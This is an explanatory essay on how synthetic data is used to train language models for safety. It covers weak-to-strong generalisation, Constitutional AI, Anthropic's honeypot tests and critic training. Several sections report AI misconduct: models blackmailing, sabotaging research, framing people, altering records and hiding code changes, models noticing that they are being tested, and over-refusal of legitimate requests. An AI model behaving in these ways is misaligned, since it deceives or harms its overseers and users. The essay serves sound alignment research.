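In safety data, the majority vote can favor the wrong response. If 60% of the responses to veiled stalking requests comply, lowering the temperature can push compliance toward 100%. Low temperature also favors the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the response that most sources would have given.

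In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route denoising and describe two more. They trained language models on paragraphs about invented people and places, written by simulated experts. In the denoising test, each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. A model trained on paragraphs from 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

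The second route, selection, can work even if most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. For two sources, a and b, transcendence requires that

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is the quality of a source's answers to a question, and g is the share of that question's answers that come from the source. On average, sources that answer a question better must also supply a larger share of its answers. When there were enough simulated experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects, the model was almost always right, although each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

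Safety data can easily violate this condition. When someone on a forum asks how to read a partner's messages, people who object may scroll past while those who know of a tracking app reply, so most of the answers come from the worst source.

The third route, generalisation, combines facts that no single source had put together. One expert might know where a woman was born and another which river runs through that town, and the model must name the river in her birthplace. It got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing from patterns in the data. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%. A generator could construct a good payroll-folder example by combining a system administrator's knowledge that some deletions are permanent with an ordinary rule about other people's property. This is the only one of the three routes that leads to situations no source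 has covered, and the results suggest it is also the least reliable.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A model can also outperform a single flawed source. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels:

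share of gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If these three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for keeping to its own confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the tested task closest to safety training.

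Burns and colleagues think the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the student learns the easy features of a task from the weak labels and gets the hard ones from its own broader pre-training. In other theories, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews, the student has greater capacity, faces a stronger penalty on complicated fits, or stops training early.

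Training for too long can undo the benefit. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models with much weaker labellers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the labellers' mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in an analysis of small image networks with plentiful data.

The kind of error matters at least as much as the number. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the strong model became far more accurate than its labels. But it hardly improved on equally accurate labels from a simpler model whose errors it could reproduce exactly. In an extreme test, they added the weak model's label to the text of each question, which made copying trivial. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

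Li and Cai give a formula for this in the case of a simple linear learner. They split the labeller's error into e_in, the part that the learner is able to represent, and e_out, the part that it isn't:

labeller's error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

learner's error = A + |e_in|²

A is the error the learner would make even with perfect labels. The learner also reproduces all of e_in but filters out e_out, so it is more accurate than the labeller only if |e_out|² is greater than A. In one example, the labels have an average squared error of 5, and the learner's error is 3 if most of the label error is in e_out and 6 if most of it is in e_in.

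Large language models aren't linear learners, but the formula suggests they will inherit safety errors that follow a simple rule, such as "polite requests are harmless", which any language model can represent. A tired reviewer's random slips follow no rule, so they are hard to learn and tend to average out. In the main experiments, larger models copied fewer of the weak model's errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human errors, which could make those errors easy to imitate.

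Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examined errors caused by unbalanced data. In one of their image sets, the background usually indicates the type of bird, and a model that relies on it fails on the unusual pictures. They separately varied the share of unusual pictures in the weak model's training data and in the set it labelled for the strong model. In their theory, the strong model always outperforms the weak one if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the strong model may do worse however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. In experiments on real images, when the weak model was trained on unbalanced data, the strong model's advantage over it shrank as the pictures it labelled became more balanced. By analogy, a developer who adds thousands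 of Portuguese requests but keeps a labeller trained almost entirely on English may get less improvement than expected.

### Knowing the right answer and giving it by default

A generator's default behaviour is how it responds to a bare request. With a suitable prompt or a little training, it may reliably give a better answer.

Goel and colleagues separated what a strong model could already know from what it learned from a weak labeller, in a weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They trained one copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a rough guide to what it could know, and another on the weak model's labels. On questions that the first copy got right and the labeller got wrong, the second copy was right 71.9% of the time, though the labeller could not have taught it those answers. On questions that only the labeller got right, the second copy was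 right 42.2% of the time, so some knowledge did pass from the weak model to the strong one. The gains were larger when the weak and strong models initially made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy).

Other experiments suggest that models have abilities that don't appear in their usual output. On many tasks, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models Burns and colleagues tested. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text the models had written themselves, with no prompt, teacher or judge. A Qwen model got better at reasoning, mathematics and code, although its largest gain in mathematics faded with further training. A LLaMA model improved only on multiple-choice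 comprehension and got worse at code. The researchers conclude that such training amplifies abilities a model already has but does not reliably create missing ones.

Telling the generator the standard, for instance by putting a constitution in its prompt, is a form of conditioning. The generator then predicts what usually follows the request and the standard together, rather than the request alone. Suppose 30% of the responses to stalking requests in its training text came from careful writers, so it responds carefully 30% of the time, and a statement like "Don't help one adult monitor another in secret" is nine times as likely to appear with a careful response as with a careless one. By Bayes' rule, adding that statement to the prompt raises the odds of a careful response from 30:70 to 270:70, or about 79%. If the training text contained no careful responses, the odds would stay at zero.

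In this simple model, the standard serves only as a clue about whom to imitate. Generators that have learned to follow instructions can also apply a rule to cases where they haven't seen a careful response, and the rule itself may be new information. Anthropic's experiments in which Claude rewrites training responses use both effects.

Conditioning works best when the generator's default output is skewed. If a generator writes scheming AI characters because science fiction is full of them, the prompt can specify a different kind of character, since the training data also describes plenty of conscientious people. Conditioning can also override wrong labels if the generator learned the correct answer from other data. A model trained on survivors' accounts of stalking may recognise a veiled request for help with stalking when the prompt tells it to look for one, even if the reviewers' labels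 implied that such requests were harmless.

Instructions help much less when the generator lacks knowledge. If every source it learned from gave the same wrong figure for a safe dose of a medicine, asking for accuracy won't correct it, and the developer has to supply the right figure. In unfamiliar situations, a rule helps only if the generator detects that it applies. For example, "Ask before deleting anything you can't restore" protects a payroll folder only if the generator detects that there is no other copy. Developers also can't write an instruction against a trait that nobody has noticed.

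A standard can also introduce a shared error. If the constitution contains the false claim that employers may read anything on a work phone, every example written under it may repeat the mistake. Sampling more examples or using more generators with the same constitution won't average the mistake out.

Developers can find out which kind of flaw they have by asking experts to run their test cases through the generator with and without the standard in the prompt, then grade the answers without knowing which are which. If the answers are good only with the standard, the generator has the knowledge but a poor default, and the developer can keep the standard in the prompt when generating data. If the answers are bad both times, the developer should try other prompts and some solved examples before concluding that the knowledge is missing, because one failed prompt is weak evidence. If nothing works,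 the developer needs another source of correct answers.

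## Writing refusals, critiques and safe agent trajectories

When a generator answers well only with the standard in its prompt, the developer can collect those answers, delete the standard from the prompts, and train the learner on what remains. Several well-known methods for writing safety data work this way. Kutasov and colleagues describe one of the more detailed versions, which they used to write conversations where a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma.

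The first step is to break the standard into parts, since a whole constitution gives the generator little idea of what any one example should be about. They showed Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests), and asked for a list of relevant principles. An organisation with firmer rules can split them by hand. The IBM software from Baracaldo and colleagues stores each risk as a separate entry, with one list of things a reply may contain and another of things it can't.

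The next step is to write varied prompts. A model asked for a thousand dilemmas in one go tends to repeat itself, so in the Anthropic procedure Claude lists several types of prompt for each principle, invents a scenario for each type, and then writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the user's message. Claude then reviews and rewrites each prompt. The guidance for this review lists faults common in synthetic data, such as users who introduce themselves by name, long and tidy messages with more background than a person would type, and system prompts that all start with "You are". Some system prompts also claimed to provide tools or information that were visibly missing. This spoils the response too, because the model uses its reply to explain that the premise is false.

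The generator then drafts a response with extra guidance in its system prompt. A new instance of the model gets the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, looks for flaws in the draft, and rewrites it.

Finally, the developer removes the extra guidance before training. If x is the request, g the guidance and y the response, the generator draws responses from p(y | x, g), but the learner has to produce y from x alone. It therefore learns an average over all the guidance the developer used:

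q(y | x) = Σ p(g | x) × p(y | x, g)

If the guidance stayed in, the learner would mostly learn to behave well when it is present, which the generator could already do.

### Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment

The procedure goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful requests meant to elicit harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then asked the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer based on this critique, it advised against the idea.

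They repeated the critique and the rewrite four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the requests and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. Crowdworkers who compared the models' answers judged it less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. In a second stage, they trained it on a model's preferences between pairs of answers, which made it less harmful than the model trained on human judgements.

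Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The improvement seems to come from giving the model a second attempt while showing it the standard. A mediocre critique does little damage if the developer discards it afterwards, but it would do more if the developer trained the model on it.

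OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) is a later form, developed for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, had a model reason about the request and answer it, and deleted the policy from the prompt. A second model, given the policy, scored the results. OpenAI trained the learner on those that passed this filter, then applied reinforcement learning. The main difference from Constitutional AI is that the reasoning stays in the training data and cites the policy, so the learner is trained on the rules as well as on answers that follow them. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues applied a similar recipe to requests from existing safety datasets and published a set of only 1,000 examples.

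### The chat experiments in "Teaching Claude Why"

Kutasov and colleagues ran the most informative test of which steps matter. They measured misconduct with honeypots, tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The three main honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

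The first attempt was to train on near-copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, which yielded about 10,000 transcripts screened by a judge. Training on these transcripts lowered misconduct only to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model did even worse.

They then added guidance while sampling the responses and removed it before training. They tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, deference to people, respect for norms, uncertainty and how to object to unjust rules, and one that combined these themes. The combined instruction worked best, reducing misconduct to about 3%.

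The judge had passed both sets of transcripts, so the difference lies in how the assistant reaches the right decision. In a published excerpt generated without guidance, an agent that inspects damaged fishing boats finds staff emails suggesting it sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its reasoning on its goals and the rival's shortcomings, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In an excerpt generated with guidance, an agent facing a similar temptation reasons that altering performance data would be falsifying records. It also concludes that the comparison with its rival is unfair and that it should say so openly through the proper channels. Some of its wording resembles the deleted instruction, which described a model "deeply opposed to deception". The learner's training data omits that instruction, so these lines appear there as the assistant's own convictions.

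In the best dataset, "difficult advice", the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In the published sample, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences act without human approval more often, because attacks now move faster than analysts can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold for acting without approval. It asks what went wrong in an earlier incident, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

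| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, filtered, with the best guidance | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger honeypot set with guidance | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | – | 2% |
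| Difficult advice, final responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

The advice set contains no agents, tools or blackmail, but it matched a honeypot set 28 times its size. The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall misconduct score on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

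Almost all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Without it, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Skipping the prompt rewrite raised the rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

This is a little puzzling, because guidance alone, with no rewrite, had been enough to get the honeypot data to 3%. Honeypot transcripts may be so similar to the test that even a moderately thoughtful response carries over. Advice about a power grid is much less similar, so perhaps the response has to state its principles before the learner can apply them to its own conduct. The published experiments don't settle this.

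Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests, and training it on advice data it had written itself almost eliminated the misbehaviour. The earlier distinction between a generator's knowledge and its default behaviour explains this fairly well, because the model could recognise good conduct when it was given the constitution and a chance to revise its first draft. The format probably helped too, since an adviser has nothing to gain from the user's misconduct. But the result is not evidence that the method would work for a fault the generator cannot recognise.

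### What the experiments leave open

Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests, with Claude's help. If the company and its models overlook some kind of misconduct, it could be missing from all three, and the measured rate would still fall to 1%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests don't detect, and that other laboratories may get different results with different models. However, the common worry that a model recognises test scenarios from its pre-training data doesn't apply here, because Claude Sonnet 4 finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios.

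The experiments also don't prove that ethical reasoning caused the effect. The researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain it. But guided responses may differ from unguided ones in other ways, such as caution or attention to the rules. A cleaner test would vary only the ethical reasoning.

Outsiders can no longer learn much by rerunning the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. It suggests that developers may now train against these scenarios, and calls for harder and less public ones. Each model had only 12 runs, so the result is also compatible with a true rate of harmful actions of up to 22%.

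More varied tests do find problems. In a follow-up in summer 2026, Anthropic explored a broad range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. But results from simulations can be hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic tested two newer models on a reconstruction of a real security incident. They took harmful actions less often than the model involved in the incident, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is hard to say whether such a model would behave better in a real system or mistake it for a simulation.

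### Refusals depend on where the line is

Deciding which requests to refuse is harder than writing the refusals, because the decision depends on the product and the place as well as the request. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a tourism chatbot. Where adults may drink, their sample policy calls for a flat refusal when a minor wants beer, though the reply may mention the legal drinking age and the effects of alcohol on a developing body. Where alcohol is illegal, the chatbot declines any question about it, even a request for a recipe with wine in it, and can suggest something non-alcoholic. A generator with neither policy in its prompt will refuse whatever its own developer trained it to refuse.

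People have to make these decisions, which takes some effort. The IBM team drafted policies for 102 risks, and a generator could have written plausible refusals for all of them. The team asked five colleagues, including legal and security experts, to review the policies, and the group cut the list to 80, mostly by merging duplicates. A sixth person, who had real authority to approve policies, then rejected some of the 80 because the risks didn't seem worth mitigating in that setting.

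A developer can skip this work by copying another model's decisions about what to refuse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that reasoning models refuse harmful requests more reliably when their reasoning is switched off. They took about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests written by GPT-5 and recorded which ones a safe model refused with its reasoning off. They then trained a small classifier on those decisions and used its predictions to help train the reasoning model. After this training, a small DeepSeek model failed to refuse 5.4% of the harmful requests in one public set, down from 66.0%.

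That is a large improvement, but the safe model's decisions serve as the labels. If it refuses a nurse's legitimate question about lethal doses, the classifier learns the same over-refusal. Writing more requests won't change the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. Having people who know the policy judge a few hundred borderline cases would at least show where that boundary is.

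Tone matters as well. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their model preachy. When people asked about terrorism or racism, it reassured them that they were valued and cared for. Rewording some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

### Critiques and planted faults

To write a good critique, the generator first has to find what is wrong, and a reviewer who missed the fault won't notice that the critique missed it too. Planting a known fault avoids this problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code,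 knowing what a good one should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

Reviewers preferred model-written critiques to those written by human contractors 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both natural and planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more without a known bug to refer to, which made the training signal noisier.

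Researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. Second reviewers gave substantially lower ratings to 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% of answers they reviewed without a critique. But CriticGPT also made up bugs more often than people did, so developers can't accept its reports without checking them.

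Safety critiques could work the same way. A developer could take a careful answer about a partner's phone and add one sentence explaining how to read the messages, or take a safe agent trajectory and remove the step where the agent checks for another copy of the payroll folder. The developer then knows what the fault is and where it is, whether or not the generator would flag it.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to spot. Models, by contrast, tend to plant faults that are too easy to spot. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* gives examples from mathematics of a generator planting crude mistakes, such as misunderstanding absolute values or using the wrong price range.

 

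That 2025 paper contrasts them with the subtler errors that models make when they work through complex problems.

Even a close resemblance may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Qwen, Gemma and Llama) to catch mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced each of one to four correct steps with a wrong step, an exclamation that it was a mistake, and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the exclamation and the correction, but not the wrong step. To test the models, they cut each solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. Some of these errors came from the program that had planted the training errors, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the model trained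 only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Noticed the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Noticed the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Noticed the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

To check whether the program planted the wrong kinds of error, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted multiplication errors for the same step. More than 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit, so the program could produce the right kinds of error. But it put them at random places, including steps the model would have got right, whereas natural errors occur where the model itself tends to go wrong. When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it wrote the same wrong step again a quarter of the time.

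These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they were checking arithmetic much like their own. CriticGPT was far larger, and people had picked its planted bugs to be hard for an existing critic, which may be why its skill carried over to natural bugs. Planted faults can also be better training data than faults labelled by a model. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trained critics for agents that operate computer screens, using 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones. The critic did clearly better when the researchers constructed the wrong actions than when a GPT model labelled actions as wrong. So planting faults is a good way to get correct labels, but the developer still needs a test set of natural faults that people found.

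### Trajectories and imagined consequences

A trajectory includes what happened after each action, and a generator that writes the whole trajectory has to make up those results. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a typical pipeline. It filters a set of example trajectories, then prompts a model with them and with descriptions of the tools. The pipeline never runs the tools, so the model makes up their outputs as it writes new trajectories. A final check removes malformed trajectories.

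*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly predict the results of tool calls. It used 400 calls from 167 software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, a model received the complete state of the environment and the tool's code, and had to predict both the message the tool would return and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. This task is easier than writing a trajectory from scratch, where the generator also has to remember everything that happened earlier.

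All seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the state correctly 99 to 100% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10 to 23% of the time when something did. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72% with a single change, and no model got above 4% with five. The models often missed side effects, the updates an action causes beyond its main purpose.

The mistakes are also hard to see. For four of the models, in 50 to 64% of the failures that involved three or more changes, the predicted message was exactly right even though the predicted state was wrong. Suppose an agent deletes the payroll folder and the simulated tool reports, as a real one would, that it has deleted one folder. The real deletion would also have removed the synchronised copy on the accountant's computer, but the generator leaves that copy in place, so the agent can restore the folder three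 steps later. The learner is then trained on a careless deletion that did no harm, and a reader who checks the transcript for plausibility would find nothing odd.

The figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, and some values, such as the time on the system clock, can't be predicted without running the code. They also ran the models in their main comparison with reasoning switched off. A small model they trained for the task got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, but it too failed on almost every call with five or more changes.

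Agents can still learn useful skills in simulated environments. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) trained agents only on simulated screens and found that they improved significantly on tests with working websites and phone apps. On the website test, one of them beat an agent trained on trajectories from the test environment itself. But these tests measure whether the agent completes its task. If a simulator leaves out side effects, an agent can still learn from it where buttons usually are, but it can't learn which side effects to worry about.

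A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the generator invent the situation and then running the tools for real. The generator makes up the folders, the emails and the user's request, a program creates them on an isolated computer, and the agent runs its commands there. The record then shows which files the agent actually deleted. This takes more resources than generating text alone, and the generator still has to imagine what the computer can't supply, such as how the accountant reacts on Monday morning.

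A model can learn some things about acting safely as an agent from data that doesn't simulate the results of any actions. In the difficult-advice conversations, for example, the assistant only discusses what someone should do. In another experiment, which also needed no simulated tool output, Kutasov and colleagues took harmful chat requests, left the user's message unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these prompts improved honeypot results faster than learning on the plain chats alone, by a small but significant margin.

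## Matching the generator to the model that will learn from it

Even flawless examples from a generator can suit one learner better than another. A similar problem arises in statistics when the model used to impute missing data is incompatible with the analyst's method. Meng called such pairs uncongenial, and they can give the analyst a wrong answer even when the imputations look sensible.

Congeniality is the absence of such a clash. *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* (Xie and Meng, 2017) presents Meng's 1994 definition of it as two conditions. Let θ be the quantity the analyst wants, Z_obs the observed data, Z_mis the missing data and Z_com the two together. The subscripts A and I mark the analyst's and the imputer's models.

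The first condition is that the analyst's usual method for complete data must agree with some Bayesian model. Whatever complete dataset the analyst receives, the method's estimate and variance must equal the mean and variance of θ under that model:

estimate(Z_com) = E_A(θ | Z_com) and variance(Z_com) = V_A(θ | Z_com)

The second condition is that the imputer's model and this Bayesian model make the same predictions about the missing data:

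P_I(Z_mis | Z_obs) = P_A(Z_mis | Z_obs)

If both conditions hold, Rubin's rule with very many imputations gives exactly the answer that the analyst's model would have given from the observed data alone. The analyst gets it without modeling the missing data.

Congeniality depends on both the imputer and the analyst. An imputer who assumes the data follow a bell curve is congenial to an analyst who takes the mean but not to one who takes the median, because the median is the natural estimate under a different curve.

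### A slope cut in half

Suppose 1,000 people have a recorded predictor x and an outcome y that equals x plus random noise, so the true slope of y on x is 1. Both x and the noise have a variance of 1. A coin toss decides whether each person's outcome goes missing, so half the outcomes are missing completely at random. The imputer ignores x and fills each gap with a random draw from the observed outcomes.

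The slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is 1 in the observed half and 0 in the imputed half, where the outcomes have nothing to do with x:

slope = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1 = 0.5

| Treatment of the 500 missing outcomes | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.0 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Impute them using x | 1.0 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Impute them ignoring x | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

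The bad imputations have the right average and spread, so nobody would find a fault by looking at the outcomes alone. A larger survey would only narrow the interval around 0.5. The good imputations do no better than dropping the incomplete records, because this imputer adds no information beyond the observed data.

In safety data, x might be whether a hospital has confirmed that the person asking about lethal doses is a nurse, and y whether the assistant answers. Suppose careful reviewers wrote examples in which the assistant answers 90% of confirmed nurses and 10% of everyone else, a difference of 80 percentage points. A generator then adds an equal number of examples in which the assistant always refuses. In the combined data, the assistant answers 45% of nurses and 5% of others, so the difference shrinks to 40 points. If the generator writes all the examples, the difference is zero, and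 the learner can't learn from them that context matters, even if each refusal reads well.

### When the true, imputer's and analyst's models disagree

Xie and Meng compare three models: the truth (which they call God's model), the imputer's and the analyst's. Rubin's variance can be wrong even under their assumption that the imputer's and analyst's models both allow for the truth and differ only in what else they assume.

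In their first example, the analyst wants the average of some measurements. The observed values have a variance of 1 and the missing ones a variance of σ². The imputer knows this, but the analyst gives every value equal weight. If n is the number of observed values, f the missing share, T Rubin's variance and V the true variance of the estimate, then

n(T − V) = 2f(1 − f)(σ² − 1)

With half the values missing, T is only 62.5% of the true variance when σ² = 0.25, and 2.5 times the true variance when σ² = 4. These errors arise because the analyst weights all values equally, which is inefficient when some are noisier than others. Equal weighting is not self-efficient here, in Xie and Meng's term, because the analyst could improve on the complete-data estimate by blending it with the estimate from the observed part.

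For self-efficient procedures, the outcome depends on whether the imputer or the analyst assumes more. An imputer who assumes less than the analyst doesn't harm the variance estimate and can protect the analyst from a mistake. Suppose an analyst wants the average income of Asian Americans, and both income and the chance of answering the survey depend on whether a person was born in the United States. The analyst's file leaves out birthplace, but the imputer has it and imputes the two groups separately, so the analyst still gets a valid average. If the groups turn out not to differ, imputing them separately makes the interval somewhat wider.

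A learner would benefit less from this kind of hidden knowledge, because it has to decide individual cases. If the generator can see that a user is a nurse but the learner's copy of the example omits that fact, the learner sees the same request answered in one example and refused in another.

An imputer can also help by assuming more than the analyst does. Suppose two groups have the same average, the imputer knows it, and the analyst estimates each average separately. The imputations use data from both groups, so each estimate is more precise than the analyst could make alone, and its interval still covers the truth often enough. But sharing data also correlates the errors in the two estimates, and the analyst's variance for their sum may not account for this. With 100 people in the first group, all observed, and 200 in the second, half of them missing, Rubin's variance for the sum is 0.01875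 and the true variance is 0.02125.

As a simple safeguard, Xie and Meng suggest doubling Rubin's variance, T. Under their assumptions, 2T is never below the true variance, however badly the models conflict. For a single quantity, a less conservative version adds the standard errors √U and √B instead of the variances.

Doubling doesn't remove bias. In the slope example, it widens the interval to between 0.35 and 0.65, which still excludes 1, because the imputer ruled out the true relationship by treating x and y as unrelated. Xie and Meng therefore repeat the long-standing advice to include as many variables and relationships in the imputation model as practical. Analysts have almost no chance of suspecting a restriction that the imputer built in, let alone undoing it.

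### Data that replace the original entirely

Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2023), in *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data*, restate the condition for analysts who receive only synthetic records. The analyst and the data provider are congenial if they would draw the same conclusion about the quantity Q from any dataset X*:

p(Q | X*, I_S) = p(Q | X*, I_A)

I_S is the provider's background knowledge, and I_A is the analyst's. The analyst receives many synthetic datasets, analyzes each one as if it were real, then pools the conclusions.

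Even with congeniality, the synthetic datasets must be larger than the original. Imputed data keeps the observed values, but synthetic data is an entirely new sample from the provider's model, which adds sampling noise. For the mean of a normal distribution, the formulas of Räisä and colleagues imply that synthetic datasets c times the size of the original give a pooled variance of about 1 + 2/c times the right value. That is three times the right value at equal size, 1.4 times at five times the size and 1.1 times at twenty. Räisä and colleagues judge a factor of five decent and a factor of twenty rather good, provided there are also enough datasets.

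The additional records only remove noise, as in Gan and Liu's bound. In one simulation, the analyst assumed a variance that was too small, and the pooled result still converged to the provider's conclusion. In another example, the analyst wanted to estimate the variance but disagreed with the provider about the mean, and the pooled result converged to neither party's conclusion. Similarly, a developer who generates a hundred times more examples may be training the learner to reproduce the generator's judgments more exactly.

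### The learner's own answers as the closest target

For language models, a rough counterpart to congeniality is how well the generator's examples match what the learner would have written. This is only an analogy, because fine-tuning a chatbot doesn't produce an estimate with a variance, and neither Meng's conditions nor the doubling rule applies to it.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measure this agreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

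KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log[r(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero when the distributions r and p are identical, and it is large when r often gives answers that are rare under p. Swapping r and p changes the result.

They treat safety retraining as a projection, which means finding the nearest permitted point. A distribution is permitted if a safety filter accepts every answer it gives, and the nearest one has the smallest divergence from the learner as it was before retraining. Let p be that original learner, α the share of its answers that the filter accepts, and p⁺ its distribution once the rejected answers are gone. For any permitted r,

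KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so the learner's own filtered answers are the unique closest target. Suppose a learner complies with a dangerous request 60% of the time, refuses with an explanation 30% of the time and refuses curtly 10% of the time. Three-quarters of its filtered answers are explained refusals, and the divergence is 0.92. A generator that always refuses curtly also passes the filter, but its divergence is 2.30.

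This is nearly true by construction, since the distance is measured from the learner. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't determine how well the trained model will perform, so the experiments matter more than the lemma.

A learner that usually complies produces few refusals to keep. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They filter the answers and train on them without the instruction. The instruction can change which refusals the model writes, and this adds some divergence of its own. If λ is the share of harmful requests, G_b and G_h are an outside generator's excess divergence on harmless and harmful requests, and H is the excess from the instruction, then the learner's answers remain the closer target on average when

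(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h > λH

The table shows results for one learner, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. SafeChain's answers come from a larger DeepSeek model, and STAR-1 is the set of 1,000 examples by Wang and colleagues.

| Training data | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| SafeChain | 43.7% | 2.0% | 73.9% |
| STAR-1 | 33.7% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
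| The learner's own filtered answers | 9.6% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

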